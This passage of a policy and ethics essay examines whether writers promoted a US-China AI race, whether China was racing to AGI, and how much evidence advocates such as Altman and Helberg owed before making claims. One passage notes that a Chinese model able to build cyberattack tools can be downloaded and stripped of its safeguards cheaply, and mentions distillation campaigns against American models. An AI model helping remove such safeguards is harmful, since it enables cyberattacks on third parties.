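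A more damaging objection concerned the critic's claim that national framing is "definitionally" dangerous once it leads to the kind of failure Sears describes. A reader pointed out that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition, and the critic conceded that the wording was poor and the definition slippery. That leaves the case studies as evidence, but they have another possible explanation. When two great powers already distrust each other, their rivalry could produce both the nationalist framing and the failure to cooperate, in which case Sears's pattern would appear even if the framing had no effect.

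The political commentator Richard Hanania accepted more of Aschenbrenner's assumptions, including superintelligence by about 2027, and still thought the essay might backfire. He reasoned that Chinese interest in AGI hurts America whether or not superintelligence is easy to control. If it is hard to control, America would want to be able to slow down without China's agreement. If it is easy, America should press ahead for the benefits whether or not China is interested, and drawing China's attention to AGI would only give America a stronger rival.

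Hanania reports that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the essay might alert China, Aschenbrenner called it a tough trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. Hanania thinks this overlooks a more likely route, through Washington. He argues that if the essay persuades enough people there that AI is mainly a military matter, Chinese officials will notice and adopt the same view, whether or not Xi Jinping reads it.

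This supplies a link that Merton's bank example doesn't need. Hanania supports it by arguing that governments often copy their peers without calculating what would make them powerful. For example, Chinese leaders could have seen genetic enhancement as a route to national strength, but China has stricter rules on it than America does, and a court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years after he created a gene-edited baby. Hanania thinks this is partly because no Western government treated the technology as a security question. These examples suggest that Beijing takes cues from abroad, but not that it takes them from essays, and American chatbots and data centres might have got its attention anyway.

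His preferred remedy, quietly tightening security at the labs, also has a drawback. Companies can do some of this without publicity, but it is hard to get a democracy to pay for an expensive programme without telling the public why.

Aschenbrenner's answer to Patel weakens the messenger's defence. He knew that publishing might change what China did, and decided it was worth the risk. Publishing was therefore a decision to intervene, though it may have been a reasonable one.

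### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any text on the AI race.

- **Does the author recommend racing?** The reasons matter more than the grammar. Some reasons support a prediction, and others only make sense as reasons to do something.
- **Does the author present the alternatives fairly?** A fair author describes them in a form their supporters would recognise, and is as hard on the costs of racing as on the costs of restraint.
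- **Is the text addressed to people who can act on it?** This can't show promotion by itself, since an intelligence analyst may give a president a perfectly neutral estimate. It does help to show what a speaker is trying to achieve, and it raises the cost of a mistake.
- **Would the author welcome being proved wrong?** Someone who warns of a flood is delighted when it stays dry. Since nobody can read an author's mind, it is better to look at whether they said what would change their view, and whether they correct themselves.

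| Text | Recommends racing? | Fair to alternatives? | Readers who can act? | Would welcome being wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison of American and Chinese models | No | Doesn't need to discuss them | Sometimes | Yes, and would correct the figures |
| "AI 2027" | No | Partly | Yes, among others | Yes |
| "Situational Awareness" | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | In part |
| The Commission's recommendation | Yes, explicitly | Mentions none | Yes, Congress | Makes no forecast to check |

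If a testing organisation gives the same problems to American and Chinese models and finds the Chinese ones four months behind, publishing that neutral comparison is clearly not promotion, even if a lobbyist quotes it the next day. The testers have still chosen to compare only two countries, and to measure how good the best models are rather than how many factories use them. If they headline the result "China closes in", they have started to promote a race.

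"AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in 2025. It depicts an American project racing a Chinese one and then splits into two endings. According to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a hostile account, safety measures lead to a wonderful future in the "Slowdown" ending, while "Race" ends with superintelligent AI dominating the galaxy. In a passage quoted there, leaders must keep building more capable AI "in their eyes" or lose catastrophically to China. The phrase "in their eyes" carefully attributes this belief to the characters. Kokotajlo and colleagues also promised prizes for the best rival scenarios, a clear sign that they were open to correction.

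Readers can remember a vivid race longer than the story's moral. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal an American model, and an official could easily finish reading it thinking that America needs to move faster. That misreading would be foreseeable, and the scenario's writers might bear some responsibility for it, but they would not have promoted a race.

Aschenbrenner's essay is harder to place than the table suggests. He recommended racing, and his statement that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win" is a prescription rather than a forecast. He argued against a treaty, but according to his critic he dismissed pausing with little more than the remark that it is "clearly not the way". Rendall and colleagues add that he seemed to assume America could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it. That assumption leaves out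 a large risk of the option he preferred.

He does better on the question of whether he would welcome being wrong. He thought a tight race would be extremely dangerous, so he would presumably be relieved if China never entered one. But he also advised America to assume an all-out Chinese effort. A reader who follows this advice will keep racing even if no such effort appears, so evidence about China can do very little to correct the policy. On balance, the essay is both a forecast and a campaign document, and the forecast doesn't excuse the campaigning.

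The Commission asked Congress outright for a race to AGI, so its recommendation clearly promotes one. The Commission can't say it was only reporting a race, because it did not claim in its recommendation that China is in one. But giving advice was its job, not a fault. A doctor who recommends an operation is also promoting it. Calling someone a promoter means only that they have to defend their advice as well as their facts.

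### Where the line blurs

An author can promote a race without recommending anything. Someone who lists every Chinese advance and leaves out every Chinese weakness may write nothing false and never use the word "should", but most readers will still know what they are supposed to conclude. A reader can detect this kind of promotion by asking whether the description is fair, but not by asking whether it makes recommendations. Judging fairness takes more work, because it requires knowing what the author left out.

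Classifying texts is also safer than classifying people. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both urged America to win the race, later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and they compare the result to "global Russian roulette". The passage is a warning against racing by any of these tests, but it doesn't undo Schmidt and Wang's earlier calls for America to win.

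Critics of the race also use the word "race" constantly, and might spread the idea by doing so. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that the word suggests a finish line. The space race had one, which was planting a flag on the Moon, but AI has none, and countries have usually copied each other's new weapons fairly quickly. A critic who says that nobody can win the AI race rejects the finish line but still tells readers that there is a race.

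Chatham House (2023) goes further, keeping the idea of a contest but changing the criteria for success, so that a country might do well through the rule of law, a free press and economic equality. It also admits that the notion of a race makes such a conversation difficult. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy collection think the race framing is powerful because it can be self-fulfilling. If they are right, that headline also slightly risks promoting a race by using the phrase "AI arms race".

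These critics may add slightly to the belief in a race, as a reporter who writes about the queue outside a bank may add to the panic. But they recommend against a race, and it is very hard to rebut an idea without naming it. They can reduce the harm by specifying which contest they mean and who has entered it. Rendall and colleagues, for example, put "AI Race" in their title but doubt in the abstract that China has joined one yet.

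## Was China racing to AGI?

If China was not already racing to AGI, advocates who said it was were wrong, and their advice needed some other support. The Chinese government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, and some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but neither fact shows that the government was trying to reach AGI before the United States. A government trying to do that would probably name AGI as a goal, gather the country's best chips for a few enormous training runs, spend on roughly the American scale and keep the results to itself.

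It also matters when the evidence appeared. In 2024, nobody could have cited China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, to show that Beijing was calm about AGI, or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which alarmed Washington in January 2025, to show that China was close behind.

### What was public in 2024

When Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, China's best-known statement of its aims was still the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, which set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. In testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan (2026) describes the plan as a programme for using AI across the economy. He adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. The plan gave little reason to think that a race to AGI had begun, though it didn't rule one out, since a country that leads the world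 in AI will presumably build AGI if anyone can.

Chinese companies were doing well by then. Zhipu released its GLM-4 model in early 2024. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a September 2025 article in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, counts it among the Chinese models that matched the best Western ones. Aschenbrenner rated Chinese companies lower, thinking them at best level with America's second tier, but he expected the Chinese government to recognize the importance of AGI and help them catch up. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the government had other priorities.

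In July 2024, between Aschenbrenner's essay and the Commission's report, Xi Jinping and other leaders issued a resolution on reform and modernisation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe it as a manifesto for developing the economy and overcoming China's technological chokepoints. The resolution proposed a system for overseeing AI security and led to a law in April 2025 that promised private businesses stronger rights. A Manhattan Project for AGI would need the state to take more control of AI companies, so the law looks like a step away from one, although a government can give most businesses more freedom while taking more control of one industry.

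### What R1 showed

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of President Trump's inauguration. Its previous model, V3, had come out in late December 2024, about five weeks after the Commission asked Congress for a race to AGI.

R1 was good evidence that Chinese labs could stay close to American ones with much less computing power. Chan explains several of the methods they use. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) are active for each piece of text, which reduces the computing power needed to run a very large model. Quantisation stores those numbers less precisely, which saves memory but can reduce the model's quality. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic attributed some of them to DeepSeek.

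If distillation explains much of the progress, the small gap is less alarming than it looks. A lab can get within a few months of the leading models by distilling them, but it would find it much harder to overtake them that way. Chan thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because Chinese labs have also published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

R1 was much weaker evidence about what the Chinese government wanted. A company built the model and let anyone download it, which would be a strange thing to do in a contest for permanent dominance. Even Americans worried about R1 disagreed about how to respond. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took it as a reason to deregulate, while *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several analysts saw it as a reason to restrict China's AI efforts rather than speed up America's.

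### What Chinese companies want

As Transformer acknowledges, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they hope to build AGI. Critics of the race framing tend to answer that the Chinese state has no such goal, which holds China to a stricter test than America. People who say that America is racing to AGI mostly mean OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a White House adviser has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. If the ambitions of private companies are enough to count a country as racing, then China is racing too.

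The critics have a better reply, which is that American AI companies are much better funded than Chinese ones. By Transformer's figures, Zhipu has raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies' plans average over $160 billion each, roughly nine times as much.

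Small budgets are weaker evidence against a race than they seem, though. American export controls and a shortage of capital both constrain Chinese labs, so they may be spending little because they can't spend more. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for labs in this position to bet everything on computing power and AGI. An advocate of racing could fairly answer that these labs may still want to reach AGI first, and would speed up if the constraints eased.

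People in China who talk about AGI may also not all mean the same thing. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a technology with uses in many industries. Zhu Songchun, who heads an institute in Beijing devoted to general AI, doubts that anyone will reach AGI just by giving language models more computing power. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. A Chinese lab that takes this view could be pursuing AGI seriously by working on robots, and Americans who look only for giant data centres would miss it.

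### What Beijing planned after R1

Some of what China did in 2025 looked like preparation for a contest. Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns, and the Bank of China announced a plan to invest 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites both. In April, Xi called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI", although Wong (2025), in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, points out that Xi did not name the United States.

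These are signs that Beijing takes AI seriously as a source of national strength. But a government competing over AI adoption would also want to protect its experts and fund its industry, so these signs are weak evidence that China was racing to AGI.

The Chinese government's most comprehensive plan for AI, the "AI+" initiative of 2025, is evidence against an AGI race. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The plan is to use AI across different industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the plan closely resembles the Communist Party's view of AI six years earlier, as a tool for reaching its other goals.

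Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note in The Wire China that the government pushed harder for adoption after GLM-4 and V3 had shown what Chinese labs could do. Beijing chose to spread AI through the economy just when it had its best reason yet to think that it could win a race to AGI. The two also report that most of the government's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough. The push for adoption is probably the best evidence against a state-led race, because it was a choice and not just the result of a chip shortage.

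The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026, says that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any particular approach. A more suspicious reader could reply that AI+ didn't mention AGI but the next major plan did, so the government's interest in it is growing.

The same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, particularly in semiconductors. Its language on general AI is much milder, which suggests that the planners considered it less urgent.

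Chan says China has something like a Manhattan Project for chips, an effort to make nearly everything in the semiconductor supply chain at home. He says it sped up sharply after American restrictions. American Affairs (2026) says Beijing's top industrial priority is making chip-making equipment domestically. China would need this programme if it wanted AGI, but also if it feared losing its supply of chips for cars, phones and missiles.

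Transformer also found no concerted move to centralise computing power, which it considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI of the kind Silicon Valley has in mind. The state does help companies with funding and computing power, and one key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund is AI with a physical body, such as robots. But subsidising many competing companies leaves chips scattered among them instead of pooled, as they would be in a crash programme.

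### How far behind China was in late 2026

The gap in computing power is still wide. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. He expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's, although Huawei makes up part of the difference by linking large numbers of chips together, which uses more power. Chinese-made chips accounted for 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of that market.

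The two countries' models are much closer. Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones, and saw a clear American lead in mathematics, programming and long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) also treats the United States as the overall leader in AI, but warns strategists not to fixate on the reasons for its current lead, because China will draw on different strengths as the technology changes.

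The most worrying recent comparison concerns hacking. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese models in American businesses, announced in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The chairmen write in the foreword, which is on the House Committee on Homeland Security's website, that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that nobody can still assume China is safely six months behind in this field.

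A five-month lag is not much shorter than a six-month one, so this does not show that China has caught up. But "safely" no longer holds, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. A short lag offers little protection when the capability itself is dangerous, and on this point Aschenbrenner's worry about slim leads looks more justified than it did in 2024.

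### What American officials now say China wants

Over seven months, the House chairmen's committees examined records from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, consulted AI developers and received classified briefings. The chairmen accuse China of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. They also say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep Chinese developers in business despite heavy losses, while those developers charge prices that American companies can barely match.

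The House Committee on Homeland Security says Beijing aims to win global market share and make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The chairmen compare the strategy to the spread of cheap Huawei telecoms equipment and Chinese drones. America is the only country the foreword describes as racing to build superintelligence, and the chairmen write that Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap. The chairmen are critical of the Chinese government and would have had good reason to feature a Chinese race to AGI if they had found one they could disclose.

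The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's emphasis has moved in a similar direction. Its March 2026 working paper, *Two Loops*, argues that China's advantage may come from combining free models with data from its factories. Free models take less computing power to use, so this approach depends less and less on the most advanced chips. In a passage that The News quotes, the Commission says that Chinese labs have narrowed the gap with the leading Western models.

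In August the Commission followed this with a report on data. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile account from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), says the Commission warned that treating data as a national asset could give China an edge in the AI race. Mike Kuiken, the Commission's vice chair, called a national data strategy for America its most important recommendation. In 2024, the Commission had listed a Manhattan Project for AGI first among its recommendations.

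"Silicon to Sovereignty", the AI chapter in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, is about China's bid to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. The AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), cover security checks on Chinese models in sensitive American uses, disclosure of where models come from, and chip exports. The Commission wants companies that sell advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't use up manufacturing capacity America needs. The chapter's concern and these proposals don't depend on China racing to AGI.

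### Was the race a fiction?

In his 2025 essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world started out as a fiction and "in significant regards remains" one, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes. He argues that people in the West are almost alone in promoting the stronger versions of this story, and that these versions don't fit how China talks about AI or develops it. He adds that many prominent promoters stand to benefit from investment or looser regulation.

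Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the stronger versions of the race claim, in which China seeks superintelligence and lasting dominance, and the Chinese record mostly supports him on those. He and Loke accept in The Wire China that rivalry over AI is inevitable for now. It would be wrong to call the contest over chips, factories and exports a fiction, because Beijing has entered it openly.

Several critics of the race story rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their views are not fully independent. Transformer's history draws on a paper that its author wrote with him, and Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion. He had been warning about race rhetoric since 2018, so he may have been inclined to find that the race was imaginary. But the case doesn't depend on him. Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, sees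 little in China of the American story in which one heroic lab opens a new era for humanity.

Other scholars still see a race. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. This contradicts Chan only if Ferguson means that the superpowers are racing to AGI, since two countries can compete recklessly over military AI even if only one of them cares about AGI. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but they still see no Chinese race to it, at least in public.

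### What a secret programme could hide

Public evidence cannot rule out a secret effort to build AGI. Chinese leaders have a reason to sound calm if they think American alarm will bring tighter export controls. Public plans are still better evidence than diplomatic speeches, because the government uses them to direct its own officials, and misleading thousands of them to fool Washington would hurt the government itself. But a small group could decide to pursue AGI without putting it in a five-year plan, and researchers could keep a better algorithm to themselves.

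A crash programme on the American scale would be harder to hide, because it would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many of the country's best researchers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that American intelligence agencies could look for such a programme by tracking data centres' energy use, chip smuggling and the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. It also warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody yet sees the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

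No secret programme has come to light, but how much that should reassure anyone depends on how likely such a programme would be to attract public notice. To take invented figures, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a secret programme, and that such a programme would escape public notice half the time. If nothing turns up, their estimate should fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If a programme would escape notice nine times out of ten, their estimate should fall only to about 18%.

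Outsiders can't easily learn more by asking. In July 2026, Kuiken led the Commission's first delegation to China in seven years, and he complained that many of the meetings it had sought did not take place. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, said in the article from 观察者网 that Beijing regards the Commission as a player in American policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, and sees little to gain from letting company executives speak to it candidly. American officials with classified information may know more. The House report has a classified annex, but the public cannot tell whether it concerns AGI.

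### What the record supported at each date

In June 2024, the public record supported the claims that China wanted to lead in AI, had capable labs and might one day decide to race to AGI, but not the claim that it was already racing. Aschenbrenner mostly stayed within these limits, since he predicted what China would do once it recognized the importance of AGI. More than two years later, after R1 and a great deal of American talk about superintelligence, his prediction has not visibly come true, though it has not failed either, because he set no deadline.

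The record had barely changed by November 2024, when the Commission recommended racing to AGI. The July resolution was, if anything, slight evidence that Beijing had other priorities. V3 and R1 had not yet been released, and they would have shown how good Chinese labs were rather than what the state was aiming at. The commissioners had received classified briefings and may have known something the public didn't, but nothing on the public record justified claiming that the Chinese state was racing to AGI.

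As of December 2026, the evidence has grown stronger both for and against the view that China is racing to AGI. Chinese models are closer to the American ones and some are more dangerous, the state gives their developers money and computing power, and a national plan now mentions general AI. But in the almost two years since R1, Beijing has published plans for adoption and chips instead of launching a crash programme. Most likely, some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI with limited means while their government pursues leadership in AI more broadly.

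That could change quickly, and Beijing's attitude to free models may be an early sign. The House chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced ones. A government might do this just to make more money, as Chinese companies have already begun to do with stricter licences for large customers. If Beijing also started moving the best chips and researchers into a single project, it would be much harder to argue that China was not racing.

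## How much evidence did the advocates owe before they spoke?

In November 2024 a member of the Commission told reporters that China was racing to AGI, although nothing on the public record showed that the Chinese state was doing so. Anyone who warns a government about a rival's plans has to speak before the evidence is complete, because waiting for proof usually makes the warning too late. Whether he did anything wrong depends on his evidential duty, the moral duty to have enough evidence before asserting something, which grows with the harm a false claim could do.

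### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the classic account of this duty in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have warned him it may not be safe. An overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that the ship has returned from many voyages and trusts Providence to look after so many families. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is sound. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

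Clifford thinks the owner is guilty of the deaths, because his evidence gave him no right to believe the ship was safe. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though nobody would have found out. On this view, an advocate who claimed without evidence that China was racing would have done wrong even if China turned out to be racing.

Clifford's second example is less famous but closer to the AI race. Some islanders suspect a religious minority of using unfair means to teach its doctrines to children. They form a society to stir up the public and publish serious accusations. A commission finds the accused innocent, and finds that the agitators could easily have learned this themselves. The agitators were sincere, but Clifford thinks their neighbours would no longer consider them honourable.

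The American philosopher William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that Clifford worried too much about believing something false. People can avoid that mistake entirely by believing nothing, but they will then miss many truths. A sensible standard has to weigh both mistakes. For example, someone who refuses to believe there is a fire until they see flames will rarely raise a false alarm, but may not get out of the building.

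### How sure is sure enough?

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists weigh these mistakes all the time. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. They should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had wanted to be that they would not start an uncontrollable reaction.

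Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas extended it in 2000, using studies of dioxin. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours, so even in recording the data they risked either reporting a tumour that wasn't there or missing one that was. An analyst deciding whether a Chinese official's remark about "general AI" counts as evidence of a race has the same problem.

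A little arithmetic shows how the costs set the standard. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real threat. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and keeping quiet has an expected cost of p × M. Sounding the alarm is therefore better when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which works out as:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm does three times as much harm as a missed threat, an adviser should sound the alarm only when more than 75% confident that the threat is real. If a missed threat does three times as much harm as a false alarm, anything above 25% is enough. So two advisers who agree about all the evidence and both see a 50% chance that China is racing could still give opposite advice.

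Much of the dispute over the AI race is about this ratio. An advocate may think that a false alarm would waste some money, while a missed threat could mean permanent rule by a dictatorship. If the second is 99 times as bad as the first, a 1% chance that the threat is real is enough to justify the alarm. A critic may reply that a false alarm could start a race in which somebody loses control of superintelligence, which might be as bad as the dictatorship or worse. If so, the chance that the threat is real would have to be at least 50% to justify the alarm.

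The formula also assumes that racing would prevent all the harm from a missed threat. If it would prevent only part of that harm, M should include only that part. Suppose a missed threat does three times as much harm as a false alarm, but racing would prevent only a quarter of it. M then falls from 3F to 0.75F, and the threshold rises from 25% to about 57%. This calculation does not include the dangers of the race itself.

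A low threshold of evidence can justify taking precautions without justifying stating a guess as a fact. A safety officer may evacuate a building because of a faint smell of gas, but she shouldn't tell people that she has found a leak. In reply to Rudner, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that scientists report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already pointed out that choosing a probability is itself a judgment that could be wrong, but Jeffrey's suggestion is still good advice for advocates. If an adviser tells Congress there is a 30% chance that China is racing, its members can weigh the consequences of being wrong for themselves, which they can't do if the adviser just says that China is racing.

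### Four ways to be wrong

People who make false claims can be at fault to very different degrees. A liar tries to mislead by saying something they believe is false. A reckless speaker knows the evidence may well be inadequate but makes the claim anyway. A negligent speaker doesn't notice the problem, though a careful person in the same position would. A speaker who makes an honest error has taken proper care but is still wrong.

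In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords distinguished recklessness from carelessness in the English law of fraud. The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent, which it mostly failed to get. The Lords ruled that fraud includes false statements made recklessly, without caring whether they are true, but that an honest belief is not fraud even if it is careless. Moral blame usually also extends to negligence, although Zimmerman and Rosen's strict view of ignorance would excuse most negligent people.

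### Altman and the "AGI Manhattan Project"

Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". This claim is the hardest to check. The account comes from an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, recounts that when the officials pressed Altman for a source, he replied, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that Altman made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof that never arrived.

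The two summaries of the investigation differ on whether it showed that Altman invented the story. Landymore writes that an official who looked into the matter concluded that Altman had made it all up, while Kanchwala writes that officials found no evidence of such a project. Both quote an official as saying, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Altman lied only if he didn't believe the story, and an official could establish that he was using it to raise money without knowing whether he believed it.

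In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the reporters' editor, David Remnick, says they spoke with more than a hundred people close to Altman and with Altman himself. But the verdict on the China story seems to rest on one unnamed official's account of conversations nine years earlier.

After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote a blog post calling the article "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*, he admitted to being "conflict averse" and to handling a conflict badly, and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He neither confirmed nor denied the claim about China in these remarks.

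He could reasonably defend passing on a rumour. Intelligence officials are better able than almost anyone to check one, and they would rather hear many false tips than miss a true one. If he had told them he had heard something worrying and asked them to look into it, "I've heard things" would have been a good answer. But by the New Yorker's account, he presented the project as a fact, asked for billions of dollars, and repeated the claim at other meetings without producing the proof.

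Altman may well have known how fear of a rival could help OpenAI. Landymore reports that in 2017, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's second-in-command, considered getting world powers such as China and Russia to bid against each other for its technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described this as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the countries would have to fund OpenAI because not doing so would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit, and has since called it one of many it considered. Because the plan was Brockman's, it is weak evidence about Altman's honesty, but it makes it more likely that someone at the top of OpenAI had thought about how such fears affect governments.

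If the reported account is accurate, the claim was at least reckless. It may have been a lie, though Farrow's impression suggests otherwise. He told WNYC that he doesn't think Altman is so Machiavellian, and described him as someone who tells different groups what will make them feel he shares their concerns. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk that is indifferent to the truth "bullshit". He thought it a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because liars have to keep track of what is true.

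The officials apparently checked the story and didn't act on it, so it may have done little harm. By Clifford's standard, the fault is the same however much harm it did.

### Helberg's statement to Reuters

On 19 November 2024, the day the Commission (USCC) published its report, Reuters quoted commissioner Jacob Helberg as saying that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Reuters readers would naturally have assumed that a commissioner speaking about a new official report was describing its contents.

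The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence the same day. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, he wrote that the report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, each time to recommend that America race to build it, and contained nothing to support Helberg's claim. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

Lovely's main finding holds up well. The report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), discusses Chinese AI at length, but the only mention of AGI in its summary and its pages on AI is in the recommendation.

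Lovely was less careful about some details. He wrote that the report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but this chapter alone has 626 endnotes. He was right about several technical mistakes in the chapter. The Commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, calls the company OpenAI "a closed model", and says that AI models "transmit algorithms" into text and images. Lovely says that "ChatGPT-3" occurs repeatedly, but it appears only once in the pages on AI.

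Much of what the Commission reported about Chinese AI fits poorly with a race to AGI. It found that China was having "mixed success" and that America led in computing power and models. It cited an estimate from the chairman of Alibaba that Chinese companies were at least two years behind. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models, and the head of Baidu complained that having so many wasted computing power. Regulators also required companies to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government desperate to reach AGI quickly might have relaxed such rules.

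Helberg could point to better evidence elsewhere in the chapter. The Commission described "government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced models, and a national network meant to pool computing power from data centres across China. By June 2024, the government had put about $6.2 billion into the data-centre project behind this network, and other investors, including private ones, had added more than $28.4 billion. But the Commission described the network as serving the digital economy in general, and the project was partly intended to move data centres to western provinces with cheap energy.

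Some readers thought Lovely had been unfair. One complained that he cited hardly any references, and that China's 2017 plan could not show what its leaders privately wanted in 2024. The same reader thought the technical errors were irrelevant, since people can get the details of AI wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. Lovely answered that he had also cited more recent sources, and that a commission whose top recommendation is a militarised race should have had its draft read by someone who knew that ChatGPT-3 doesn't exist.

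Such slips prove nothing about China, as the reader says, but they are modest evidence of how carefully the Commission checked its claims about AI. Lovely also argued that the Commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race was good evidence that there wasn't one. This would be convincing if the commissioners had searched hard for such evidence, but they spent most of their hearings on other subjects. Their failure to find any is therefore better evidence about Helberg's grounds for his statement than about what China was doing.

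Helberg might have relied on classified briefings at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In the letter accompanying its report, the Commission says it put the main points from its briefings in the report or, where appropriate, in a classified annex. The letter lists topics such as Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not AI. These are only examples, so the briefings may still have covered AI. If Helberg had secret evidence, he could have said he was relying on material he couldn't share, so that readers would know not to look for his reasons in the report.

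His statement is also ambiguous, because by "China" he could have meant the country's AI companies, some of which did want to build AGI. Reuters trimmed the quotation and may have cut a qualification. But most people would take "China" to mean the Chinese state when it appears alongside a proposal for a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

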